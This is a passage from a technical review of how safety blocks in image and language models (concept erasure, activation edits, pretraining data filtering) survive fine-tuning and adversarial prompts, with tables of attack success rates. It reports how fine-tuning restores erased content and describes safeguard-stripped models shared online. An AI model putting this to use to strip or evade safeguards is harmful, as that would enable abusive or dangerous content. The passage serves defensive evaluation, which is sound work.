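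If none of $n$ independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence. AEGIS's 0% for violence comes from 121 indirectly worded prompts, so the true rate for prompts like those could be as high as about 2.5%.

Hostile users also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

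$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

At a success rate of 2.5% per attempt, a hundred independent attempts have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1%, the chance is still about 10%. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests may fail every time and others may succeed easily, so a developer should also report the share of prompts that succeeded with at least one seed.

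## Testing the block after the model is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning changes the weights that hold the block, and a developer has to test two kinds of fine-tuning separately. In ordinary customisation, the user trains the model on images unrelated to the blocked category and may not know that a block exists. In deliberate retraining, the user trains the model on the blocked category to get it back. An edit can still work fairly well after ordinary customisation but fail after deliberate retraining.

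### Concept resurgence

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) studied the first case in *Unstable Unlearning*. They showed that fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept even if none of the new images show it, an effect they called concept resurgence. In one test they erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. They ran similar tests on three kinds of object and on unsafe content such as violence and self-harm. The table shows how often a classifier found the erased concept for four of the seven methods they tried. EraseDiff, like ESD, trains the weights.

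| Method | Celebrities, before | After | Objects, before | After | Unsafe content, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% | 54.7% | 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 31.7% | 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 27.5% | 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 64.9% | 67.0% |

Fine-tuning almost completely undid ESD but hardly affected UCE, which calculates its edit with a formula. However, UCE's stability on unsafe content means little because it had blocked so little of that content before fine-tuning. These tests are also harsher than fine-tuning on pictures of a pet would be, since the new images came from the same broad domain as the erased content.

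The erased concept sometimes came back in response to prompts for something else. For example, after the researchers erased automobiles from one model, it drew an automobile when prompted for an airplane. They saw this with four of the seven methods, including UCE. A developer should therefore also check pictures from harmless prompts for the blocked category.

*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) calls the person who causes such a failure an "unintentional attacker". An example is someone who trains a model with nudity erased on classical sculpture or beach photography. The pictures still look good afterwards, so the owner sees no sign that the block has weakened. Most methods that blocked well at first weakened less under LoRA than under fine-tuning of all the weights.

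### Guns after training on a dog

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, tested a case much closer to everyday use. They erased guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods, including their own, SHACE (stable-head-aware concept erasure). They then used four photographs of a particular dog to teach each model to draw it, using three common customisation methods, LoRA, DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion.

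The table gives the attack success rate for five of the methods. Co-Erasing trains the model on pictures of the concept as well as its name. ResAlign is an earlier attempt to make erasure survive fine-tuning.

| Method | Ordinary prompts, before | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion | Optimised prompts, before | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 6% | 10% | 20% | 51% |
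| UCE | 8% | 10% | 10% | 14% | 36% | 48% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 14% | 10% | 10% | 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 4% | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 10% | 16% |

After DreamBooth training on the dog, the share of ordinary prompts that produced guns rose from 2% to 24% with ESD and from 0% to 6% with SHACE. Nearly all the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 prompts per test. If so, guns appeared in 12 of ESD's pictures and 3 of SHACE's. That difference is probably real, but SHACE and ResAlign differ by only one picture. SHACE's advantage over ResAlign is much clearer with optimised prompts, which produced guns 16% of the time with SHACE and 56% with ResAlign.

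The results for nudity are more mixed. After DreamBooth, the rate of detected nudity on ordinary prompts rose from 28% to 54% for UCE, from 12% to 14% for ResAlign and from 2% to 6% for SHACE. With optimised prompts, SHACE's rate rose from 14% to 26% while ResAlign's stayed at 38%, so SHACE still blocked more than ResAlign, though fine-tuning weakened it more. The detector counted feet, armpits and bellies as nudity, so some of these detections are probably false alarms. For Van Gogh's style, SHACE had no clear lead after DreamBooth, with a rate of 4% on ordinary prompts compared with 2% for UCE.

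SHACE's block on guns also held up when the researchers changed the fine-tuning. The rate on ordinary prompts was 8% after three times as much training on the dog. It was 4% when they taught the model a person or a vase instead, and 4% with each of two customisation methods they had not used in developing SHACE. The model still learned the new subject about as well as an unedited one.

### Attention heads that barely change

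Li, Xiong and colleagues explain resurgence through attention heads. Some heads' outputs barely changed when they fine-tuned the original model. After they fine-tuned models with an erased concept, those heads' outputs were closer to the original model's than other heads' outputs were. They infer that later training tends to undo edits to these stable heads, so erasure methods should avoid changing them.

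SHACE finds and protects the heads as follows:

1. The developer fine-tunes copies of the original model on five harmless subjects, such as a cat and a backpack, and saves each copy at several points along the way.
2. For each head, the program finds the eight directions in which its outputs vary most. If the columns of $U_0$ are these directions before fine-tuning and the columns of $U_1$ are the directions afterwards, their similarity is

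$$\text{Sim} = \frac{\|U_0^{T} U_1\|_F^2}{8}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $U_0^{T} U_1$. The similarity is 1 if the head still uses the same set of directions and 0 if every new direction is perpendicular to every old one. If the head used one direction instead of eight, and that direction changed from $(1,0)$ to $(0.6,0.8)$, the similarity would be 0.36.

3. The program also compares the average length of the head's outputs before and after, $m_0$ and $m_1$, by computing $|\log(m_1/m_0)|$. Doubling and halving the length count equally.
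4. It ranks the heads, rewarding high similarity and penalizing changes in length and fluctuations between saved copies. The top 30 are the stable heads.
5. The developer erases the concept with a training target much like ESD's, but blocks any update to the weights that belong to those 30 heads. The rest of the trained weights have to absorb the edit.

To test the explanation, the researchers repeated the gun experiment with different choices of protected heads.

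| Heads protected | Ordinary prompts, before | After DreamBooth | Optimised prompts, before | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 34% | 4% | 44% |
| 30 most stable | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| 30 at random | 2% | 4% | 34% | 42% |
| 30 least stable | 0% | 4% | 28% | 38% |

Protecting some heads clearly helps, since the rate on ordinary prompts reached 34% without protection. But protecting random heads or the least stable ones worked just as well on ordinary prompts, which would be unexpected if stability were what mattered. Protecting the stable heads worked better against optimised prompts, but most of that lead existed before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the three rates by 6, 8 and 10 percentage points, or about three, four and five pictures. The experiment is good evidence for limiting which weights an erasure may change, but only weakly supports choosing them by the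 stability of the heads.

Li, Xiong and colleagues plot the heads' distances from the original model after fine-tuning. A head could also be close to the original simply because the erasure had hardly moved it.

Protecting the heads accounts for only part of SHACE's effect. When the researchers added the protection to ESD, the rate after DreamBooth fell from 24% to 10% on ordinary prompts, but only from 51% to 45% on optimised ones. SHACE also trains on generated pictures of the concept and on blends of several prompts, which make the original erasure more thorough.

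### Rehearsing the fine-tuning

ResAlign, which Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, developed, prepares the model by simulating fine-tuning during the erasure. In each round, the program fine-tunes a temporary copy, measures how much of the blocked ability has returned, and adjusts the main model to reduce it. The training minimizes

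$$H(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\,[H(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - H(\theta)]$$

where $\theta$ are the weights the developer will release and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ are those of the fine-tuned copy. $H$ falls as the model gets worse at the blocked content, and $R$ penalizes changes to everything else. The bracket measures what fine-tuning gives back.

It is hard to work out how a change in $\theta$ would affect $\theta_{\text{FT}}$, because tracking all the steps of fine-tuning needs too much memory. ResAlign instead treats the fine-tuned weights as a compromise between fitting the new data and staying close to $\theta$. With this shortcut, training takes about an hour on one data-centre chip.

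The next table shows how often NudeNet detected nudity on sexual I2P prompts after two separate harmless fine-tuning runs from the same erased model. DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB are collections of images that include people and artistic styles.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
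| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

The unedited model's rate was 36.0%, so fine-tuning on DiffusionDB undid most of AdvUnlearn's effect. AdvUnlearn had been one of the better methods against hostile prompts, so resistance to hostile prompts poorly predicts resistance to fine-tuning.

Rehearsal lowered the rate most when it was varied. After fine-tuning on DreamBench++, the rate was 22.7% without rehearsal and 18.3% with rehearsal on one fixed dataset and training setup. Varying the data lowered it to 3.2%, and varying the training setup as well lowered it to 1.9%.

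Li, Xiong and colleagues object that ResAlign depends on the kinds of fine-tuning it simulates during training. SHACE partly shares this dependence because it selects its heads using observations from three kinds of fine-tuning. A more practical drawback of ResAlign is that it can produce distorted, mosaic-like pictures when a prompt asks for blocked content. Using ESD's training target avoids much of this distortion, but the nudity rate is then 6.1% before fine-tuning and 11.8% after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB.

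Meta-unlearning, from Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, rehearses a hostile user's training instead. It tries to make relearning the blocked concept damage related harmless knowledge, such as how to draw skin. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of the model's error on blocked pictures and $g_h$ the gradient of its error on harmless ones. A small training step of size $\tau$ on blocked pictures changes the harmless error by about

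$$-\tau\, g_b \cdot g_h$$

If the developer has trained the model so that the two gradients point in opposing directions, this change is positive. The user's model can then generate nudity but no longer draws people well.

Meta-unlearning also helps against harmless fine-tuning. In Gao and colleagues' longest run on harmless images, the nudity rate for ESD rose from 6.3% to 14.8%, compared with 0% to 4.2% when they added meta-unlearning. In a comparison by its developers, ResAlign did better than meta-unlearning, which had rates of 11.3% after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ and 15.2% after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB.

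*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) criticizes meta-unlearning because legitimate training could trigger self-destruction just as hostile training does. Gao and colleagues saw no such damage after fine-tuning on harmless images, but someone training a model on medical pictures of skin might. The newer method confines the edit to weight directions that the concepts to be kept barely use, since harmless fine-tuning should leave those directions alone. It takes about 6 minutes on a consumer graphics card, while meta-unlearning takes about 2 hours on data-centre hardware. The paper describes this as a guarantee that fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure, but that claim is too strong because a hostile user has no reason to avoid those directions.

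### What carries over to folded activation edits

These image experiments tested trained edits and formula-based weight edits such as UCE, but not an activation edit folded into the weights. UCE is the closest method they tested, and its results show that using a formula instead of training does not by itself make a block last. UCE was stable for celebrities and objects and fairly stable for guns, but its rate for nudity rose from 28% to 54% in the tests by Li, Xiong and colleagues, and from 16.9% to 26.8% in Gao and colleagues' test on harmless images.

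Theory gives one reason to expect trouble. Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a toy image generator that consists of a single matrix $W$, from which the developer has projected out a concept. For one direction $s$, this means $s^{T}W = 0$, the same condition that a folded projection creates. Fine-tuning minimizes the average of $\|Wz_t - \epsilon\|^2$, where $z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$ is the noisy latent. If $\Sigma_t$ is the average of $z_t z_t^{T}$, the gradient along the erased direction is

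$$s^{T}\nabla L = 2\,(s^{T}W\,\Sigma_t - \sigma_t s^{T}) = -2\sigma_t s^{T}$$

This is never zero while the latent contains noise, whatever the new pictures show. The first training step therefore starts to rebuild the erased direction, because the toy model can't predict the noise without it. A real generator has many layers, and training may not rebuild the direction in a folded matrix in the middle of it.

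The only direct test here comes from language models. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, folded activation edits into five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary data. For a full projection, their measure of how much of the edit has come undone is

$$\rho = \frac{\|s^{T}W_{\text{FT}}\|}{\|s^{T}W\|}$$

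where $W$ is the original matrix and $W_{\text{FT}}$ is the edited matrix after fine-tuning. It is 0 if the edit is intact and 1 if the component along $s$ has returned to its original size. The average was 0.004, and no run exceeded 0.02. Unlike the toy model, these models hardly rebuilt the edited direction.

Fine-tuning sometimes reversed the edits. One edit shortened the models' answers from an average of 108 tokens to 61, and after fine-tuning on example answers the average was 69. The effect remained complete in three of the models but disappeared in SOLAR-10.7B, whose answers went from 127 tokens to 72 and then back to 128. A second edit, which changed how the models responded to harmful requests, lost 69% of its effect on average, although only about one training example in a thousand worked against it. Both effects remained almost unchanged when the researchers used reinforcement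 learning on a different dataset.

The models evidently bypassed the edit, though Glass and colleagues do not identify how. A developer therefore has to test the outputs again after fine-tuning, because a block can fail even when the edit is still in the weights. A company that hosts its own model can also recompute a runtime edit after each round of fine-tuning, but the developer of an open model cannot do this for other people's copies.

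Ordinary customisation of an image model would probably also leave most of a folded edit in place, but the block could still weaken. Training on pictures of a dog should weaken a nudity block less than training on life drawings would. If Li, Xiong and colleagues are right about stable heads, folding has an extra weakness, because it changes a matrix that combines the outputs of every head in the layer. A developer could leave the stable heads' columns of that matrix unedited, but the concept could then still pass through them.

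A useful test would fine-tune the edited and unedited models on the same data, as Glass and colleagues did, to separate the loss of the edit from the ordinary effects of training. It should include subjects both close to the blocked category and far from it, and several customisation methods. The harmful rates before and after fine-tuning are more informative than a combined score. SPQR's robustness formula gives 0.5 out of 1 to a model whose harmful rate does not change. If the rates are percentages, as its safety formula implies, a rise of five points gives a score below 0.01.

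### Deliberate retraining

It is usually easy to recover the blocked category by deliberate retraining, and defences slow the recovery but don't prevent it. When Gao and colleagues retrained an ESD model on nudity, its nudity rate reached 53.5% without meta-unlearning and 38.0% with it. For UCE, the rates were 57.8% without meta-unlearning and 43.0% with it.

Li, Xiong and colleagues don't guarantee that SHACE withstands deliberate retraining, and say that other methods of editing weights share this limitation. Li, Gu and colleagues think that perfect resistance may be impossible, because a user can teach the model the blocked content as a new subject, and these models are good at learning new subjects from a few examples. That argument applies even to an edit that removes a concept instead of avoiding it, although the user would then have to teach the model more.

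Making retraining harder also helps less than it seems to, because one person can retrain a model and share the result. This already happens with language models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 models without safeguards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) later found 12,360 repositories there linked to the removal of safeguards. About two thirds held compressed copies of such models, and 3,471 held original modified versions. The two studies counted different things, so comparing their totals does not show how fast the number is growing. The second study also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend these models.

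A counter-terrorism benchmark shows how such models behave. Adam Hadley, the founder of Tech Against Terrorism, described its first results in the July 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, a journal on terrorism. His team graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 language models to requests for help with terrorist activity. The models refused fully in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they gave a warning and then the content. Two of the models were publicly available versions without safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

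Two modified models are a small sample, and the article does not give separate rates for their original versions, so readers can't tell how much of their compliance came from the modification. A model that complies may also answer badly, since removing safeguards can make its answers worse. But each request was a single question with no follow-up, so the rates for the other models probably understate how often a persistent user could get them to comply.

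Hadley knows of no major open-weight model whose developer has published an attempt to remove the model's safeguards. Developers of image models can run this test with a cartoon character or lawful pictures of adults.

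## Comparison with filtering the training data

Fine-tuning can bring back a blocked category partly because the model learned that category before the developer added the block. If the developer instead removes the examples before training, the model ideally has nothing to suppress, so a user gains nothing by deleting the blocking code or searching for a prompt that evades it. In practice, filters miss some examples, and a model can sometimes produce a missing category by combining others it learned.

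### Combining concepts learned separately

A model that has learned cats and spectacles from different photographs can usually draw a cat in spectacles. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) explains that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual content might likewise combine the two, without having seen any abuse material. Removing known CSAM from the training data is therefore necessary but probably not enough, and the developer also has to remove either the pictures of children or the adult sexual content.

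The most drastic filter removes all images of people from the training data. An OpenAI team did this for an early image generator and could not get the model to draw a person. This suggests that the filter worked, but few customers would want such a model.

According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company trained version 2 from scratch on part of LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned images, after using an automatic classifier to filter out explicit pornography. It set the classifier's threshold at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the filter probably removed many harmless pictures too. The Decoder's *stable diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* reports that when some users protested, Emad Mostaque, who then ran the company, replied that no critic could explain why anyone should publish a model that includes both explicit content and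 images of children. He also pointed out that users could fine-tune the model on explicit content. That is a fair answer to artists, but the ability to restore what was removed is also the filter's main weakness. Stability AI used a less restrictive filter for version 2.1, and Creţu and colleagues cite later tests in which version 2 models still generated explicit images.

The remaining option is to remove depictions of children from the training data. Thorn, a child-safety organization, recommends keeping them out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow its recommendations. Creţu and colleagues chose to test this option because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit".

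### Filtering biology text from a language model

The strongest evidence in favour of filtering comes from language models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text on biology topics relevant to weapons. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for technical terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from papers on the unwanted topics. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data without further checks.
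2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and removes those that it scores above a threshold.

The first stage takes almost no computing power, so building and running the whole filter took only 0.83% as much computation as training the model. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document the blocklist catches, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training.

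The table shows scores on the WMDP biology questions, which RMU's developers also used. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt lists all four answers together. In the separate-answer version, the model rates each answer without the others in the prompt. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

| Filter | Multiple choice | Separate answers | General exam (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
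| Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when each answer was scored separately. The higher multiple-choice scores may partly reflect test-taking tricks, such as always picking the longest answer, which scores 46% on the original exam. O'Brien and colleagues removed many guessable questions but may have missed some.

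The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biology text of the kind they had filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Earlier attacks had usually undone those safeguards within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, but it quickly disabled circuit breakers, which work by training a model's activations.

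Filtering did not stop the models from using facts supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with a particular scientific abstract. When they put the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. An open model connected to a search engine could find such text by itself. However, as they point out, a person could use the same search engine, so the model may add little in these cases.

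In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat it as roughly enough to undo the filter, and estimate that one such run costs less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computing is cheap and expect the text to be harder to obtain. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and collecting truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. This obstacle is plausible but unmeasured, because nobody yet knows how good the text has to be.

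### Filtering children from an image model

Creţu and colleagues measure the strength of a filter with a security game, a method from cryptography in which an attacker plays against a system's developer. The attacker may first alter the model. They then choose a prompt and some starting noise, generate a picture, and win if it shows the unwanted content.

If each attempt wins with probability $r$, independently of the others, the difficulty is the smallest number of attempts $n$ for which

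$$1 - (1 - r)^n \ge \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the required chance of at least one win. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1 - \alpha)}{\ln(1 - r)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$, a success rate of 25% requires 11 attempts and a rate of 1% requires 299. The full measure also includes the time needed to alter the model. For a hosted model, the developer wants $n$ to be very large. For an open-weight model, alteration should take about as much effort as training a new model.

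The researchers used pictures of children wearing glasses as a lawful stand-in for the real category. They removed pictures of children from two datasets, CC3M and LAION-Face, but kept pictures of glasses, then trained image generators on what remained. CC3M has 2.3 million captioned pictures, and LAION-Face has 34.3 million pictures with human faces.

The first difficulty was detecting images of children. The researchers tried more than 20 detectors, and the best one found 93.9% of the child images in a labelled sample of CC3M, but it also flagged 35% of the images without a child. Running a more accurate combination of detectors on LAION-Face would have taken an estimated 11,920 days, so they used the same detector as on CC3M, and it found 87.3% of the child images.

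People recruited online then judged whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses and estimated the child's age.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Child images left after filtering (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Attempts needed with hand-written prompts | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts needed with automatically improved prompts | 9 | 7 |
| Extra attempts after fine-tuning, compared with the unfiltered model | 1 | 0 |
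| Average age judged by raters, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average age judged by raters, filtered model | 15.0 | 15.4 |

Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 23% per picture, so the filter made the task harder but still quite practical. The model trained on the larger dataset needed fewer attempts, probably because more child images slipped through the filter and the model was better overall. Filtering may therefore work less well for commercial generators, which are trained on billions of pictures.

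The filter had a larger effect when measured by the ages of the people pictured than by the number of attempts. The raters counted a picture as a success if they were even slightly confident that it showed a child, and many of the filtered models' successes looked like older teenagers. Fine-tuning reversed much of this increase in age too, lowering the average to 11.3 years on CC3M and 9.9 on LAION-Face.

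Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering children out of the training data gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open ones. The conclusion about open models holds for users willing to fine-tune, but those who only write prompts still need extra attempts to generate the filtered content. Fine-tuning can also defeat image edits such as SHACE.

#### A perfect filter

The filter may have failed only because it missed some images of children. To check, the researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a Pokémon that first appeared after the model had finished training, so its training data could not have included the character. They tried its name and 20 descriptions of it, each several times, and none produced the character. This is the best evidence in the study that a perfect filter would stop someone who can only write prompts.

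After fine-tuning on pictures of the Pokémon Sprigatito, Stable Diffusion drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for "kitten", which might have helped, but the model still succeeded 85 times in a repeat test with the letters scrambled. It had probably seen many other Pokémon in training, which must have made the new one easier to learn. Even so, the model combined a newly learned concept with one it had learned earlier, which a filter of this kind needs to prevent.

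#### Damage to related subjects

The filter also made the model trained on LAION-Face worse at drawing playgrounds, a harmless subject that often appears with children. LAION-Face contains only pictures with faces, and most faces in playgrounds belong to children, so the filter probably removed most of the playground pictures. CC3M has many pictures without people, and applying the same filter to it did not measurably worsen the model's playgrounds.

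A filter with fewer false alarms avoided some of the side effects on LAION-Face but made images of playgrounds worse on CC3M. The main filter also made "mother" prompts produce older-looking women on both datasets. A standard measure of overall image quality showed no significant change in most cases, so a developer who relied on it would have missed these side effects.

### Why the two results differ

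Filtering seems to survive fine-tuning in the language experiment but not in the image experiment. The most likely explanation is that the models had different amounts to relearn. A virology exam draws on thousands of separate facts, and learning how one virus spreads teaches the model little about another. An image model never trained on pictures of Sprigatito can already draw cats, leaves and cartoon outlines, and it needs only a small set of pictures to learn how to combine them.

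In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) provide good independent evidence about pictures. They trained an image generator on 9 million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and similar art. They also replaced the usual text encoder, because its developers had trained it on pictures as well as words. A check of 10,000 training images found no paintings, though 0.7% contained other kinds of art, mostly sculptures and logos.

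They then fine-tuned the model to imitate 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 paintings for each. In 76% of comparisons in a user study, people preferred its imitations to those that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced from the artist's name. Keeping paintings out of the initial training data therefore did not stop the model from learning to imitate them. The result does not show that it had learned more about art than Stable Diffusion, because it was fine-tuned on chosen examples of each artist's work.

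The results of filtering also vary among language models. Earlier studies had filtered toxic text from the training data, and O'Brien and colleagues found that models from one of these studies did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but fails for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. A model needs no special facts to be rude, so a few examples may be enough to make it rude.

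Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on another large body of knowledge by training protein sequence models without any viral proteins. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins, but their performance on other proteins barely changed. Fine-tuning on the missing protein families restored nearly all of the lost ability. For the largest model, this took around a billion tokens and at most about $80 of computing time. Relearning a whole domain can therefore be cheap for anyone who has the data, even when it takes a lot of data.

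How long a filter seems to last also depends on what the tester measures. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the training data of a language model with about a billion parameters. The filtered model then needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, roughly 1/3,000 of the 305 million tokens in the biology experiment. The models and filters were different, but the measure probably matters most. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by learning its vocabulary and style, which takes few examples, but it needs facts to answer exam questions.

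Developers would therefore benefit from estimating how many examples a model that had never seen the category would need to learn it. It would need only a few for a single character, an artist's style or a type of person, but many for a scientific field.

### Cost, timing and precision

For a developer who is already going to train a model, filtering adds little compute, but it still takes much more than computing an activation edit. O'Brien and colleagues ran their filter on 80 H100 chips for a day and a half, or about 2,900 chip-hours, while CASteer's nudity vectors took 28 minutes on one older chip. Creţu and colleagues needed eight A100 chips for nine days to check LAION-Face. They estimate that checking LAION-2B-en, which has about two billion pictures, with the same detector would take roughly ten years on a single chip. A large company could use a thousand chips and finish in about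 four days, but few academic groups could.

The larger cost is retraining the model if the filter turns out to have a gap. Ren and colleagues report that training Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 150,000 A100 hours, and that their own smaller model took over 11,000. If the weights are not already public, activation editing is therefore more practical for a category that nobody anticipated, such as a person who becomes famous after training and asks not to appear.

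Filtering is also imprecise, because a filter usually removes whole documents or pictures. Among the labelled CC3M pictures of people, only about a third of those that the best detector flagged contained a child. Removing every flagged picture would also keep the harmless material in the other two thirds out of training.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduced this loss in language models by removing individual tokens. If an article about farming mentions a disease in one sentence, their filter can hide that sentence and keep the rest. To train the filter, they took features from a sparse autoencoder, a type of network that some activation edits also use, and labelled tokens as medical if they strongly activated those features. They then trained a much smaller classifier to copy those labels, because running the autoencoder on the whole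 dataset would have taken too much compute.

For the same loss of medical ability, removing medical tokens from the training data reduced biology ability less than removing documents did. Removing tokens could also reduce medical ability much further. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The model trained with document filtering matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

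An activation edit can be imprecise too, but its developer can measure the damage to related harmless content, change the strength and test again the same day. With a filter, the developer can measure the damage only after training. They can train small models on the filtered data first, though the results may not carry over exactly to the full-size model. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering had a stronger effect on larger models.

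### Experiments that compare or combine the two

Several teams have compared filtering with RMU, which trains a language model to produce scrambled activations on unwanted text. Rathi and Radford applied RMU to an unfiltered model and then fine-tuned it on medical papers. RMU initially made the model much worse at medicine than filtering did, but the effect began to disappear almost immediately during fine-tuning. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

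Ordinary document filtering has a small advantage here, a factor of 1.5, compared with the factor of ten that O'Brien and colleagues found on exam questions. Both results favor filtering, but the size of the advantage again seems to depend on the measure.

Glarou and Jaggi tested whether RMU adds anything to a filter. They also tested their own method, DETER, which suppresses the unwanted subject throughout training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, DETER takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents the filter removed. This changes the weights based on the model's output and is not an activation edit. The table shows how much fine-tuning it took to restore medical text prediction, relative to document filtering alone.

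| Method | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1,030 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Token filtering | 1.26 | 1.51 | 1.50 | 2.16 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 1.34 | 1.43 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Document filtering with DETER | 3.05 | 4.07 | 13.53 | 20.36 |

Adding RMU after training increased the number of tokens needed for recovery by only 34% to 47%, while suppression during training increased it up to 20-fold. Even in DETER's best result, recovery took only about 2 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of the number used in the original training. When the researchers continued fine-tuning well past that point, the model's medical exam performance recovered to about the same level as with token filtering. DETER is therefore a promising way to strengthen a filter, but it does not make the filter permanent.

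At the largest size, DETER also damaged the model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep, less than RMU did. Like filtering, however, DETER does not help a developer who starts from someone else's model.

An edit can also protect a filtered model against attacks other than fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breakers to their filtered models, the models resisted answering biology questions even when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The combination also better resisted prompts containing worked examples and direct interference with the activations. But no version withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text in the prompt.

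Filtering can make a later edit less effective, because the edit relies on the model representing the concept clearly. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on clean web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then steered the models away from toxicity at runtime.

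| Training data | Steering | Toxicity score | Error on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Strong steering cut toxicity from 49.5 to 2.6, but it also made this model much worse at ordinary text. Weak steering gives a fairer comparison. The model trained on toxic text became less toxic under weak steering than the clean model did under strong steering, and it lost far less of its general ability.

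Li, Chen and colleagues explain this by how much a concept's direction overlaps with others. If $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, scaled to length one, they define its entanglement as

$$E_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Suppose toxicity has the direction $(1, 0)$ and an unrelated concept has the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Their entanglement is 0.6, so subtracting one unit of toxicity also removes 0.6 units of the other concept. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, entanglement fell as a rare feature became more common in the data. Simple classifiers also recognized toxicity more accurately in the Olmo models after those models were trained on 4chan. Both results are consistent with entanglement causing the difference in steering, but neither proves it.

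The problem may be smaller for whole subjects than for toxicity. Rathi and Radford found that a linear classifier could separate medical from other text almost as well in their filtered models as in an unfiltered one, although it performed poorly at separating neurology from infectious disease. So a developer could probably still compute a direction for medicine in a filtered model, but probably not for a branch of medicine.

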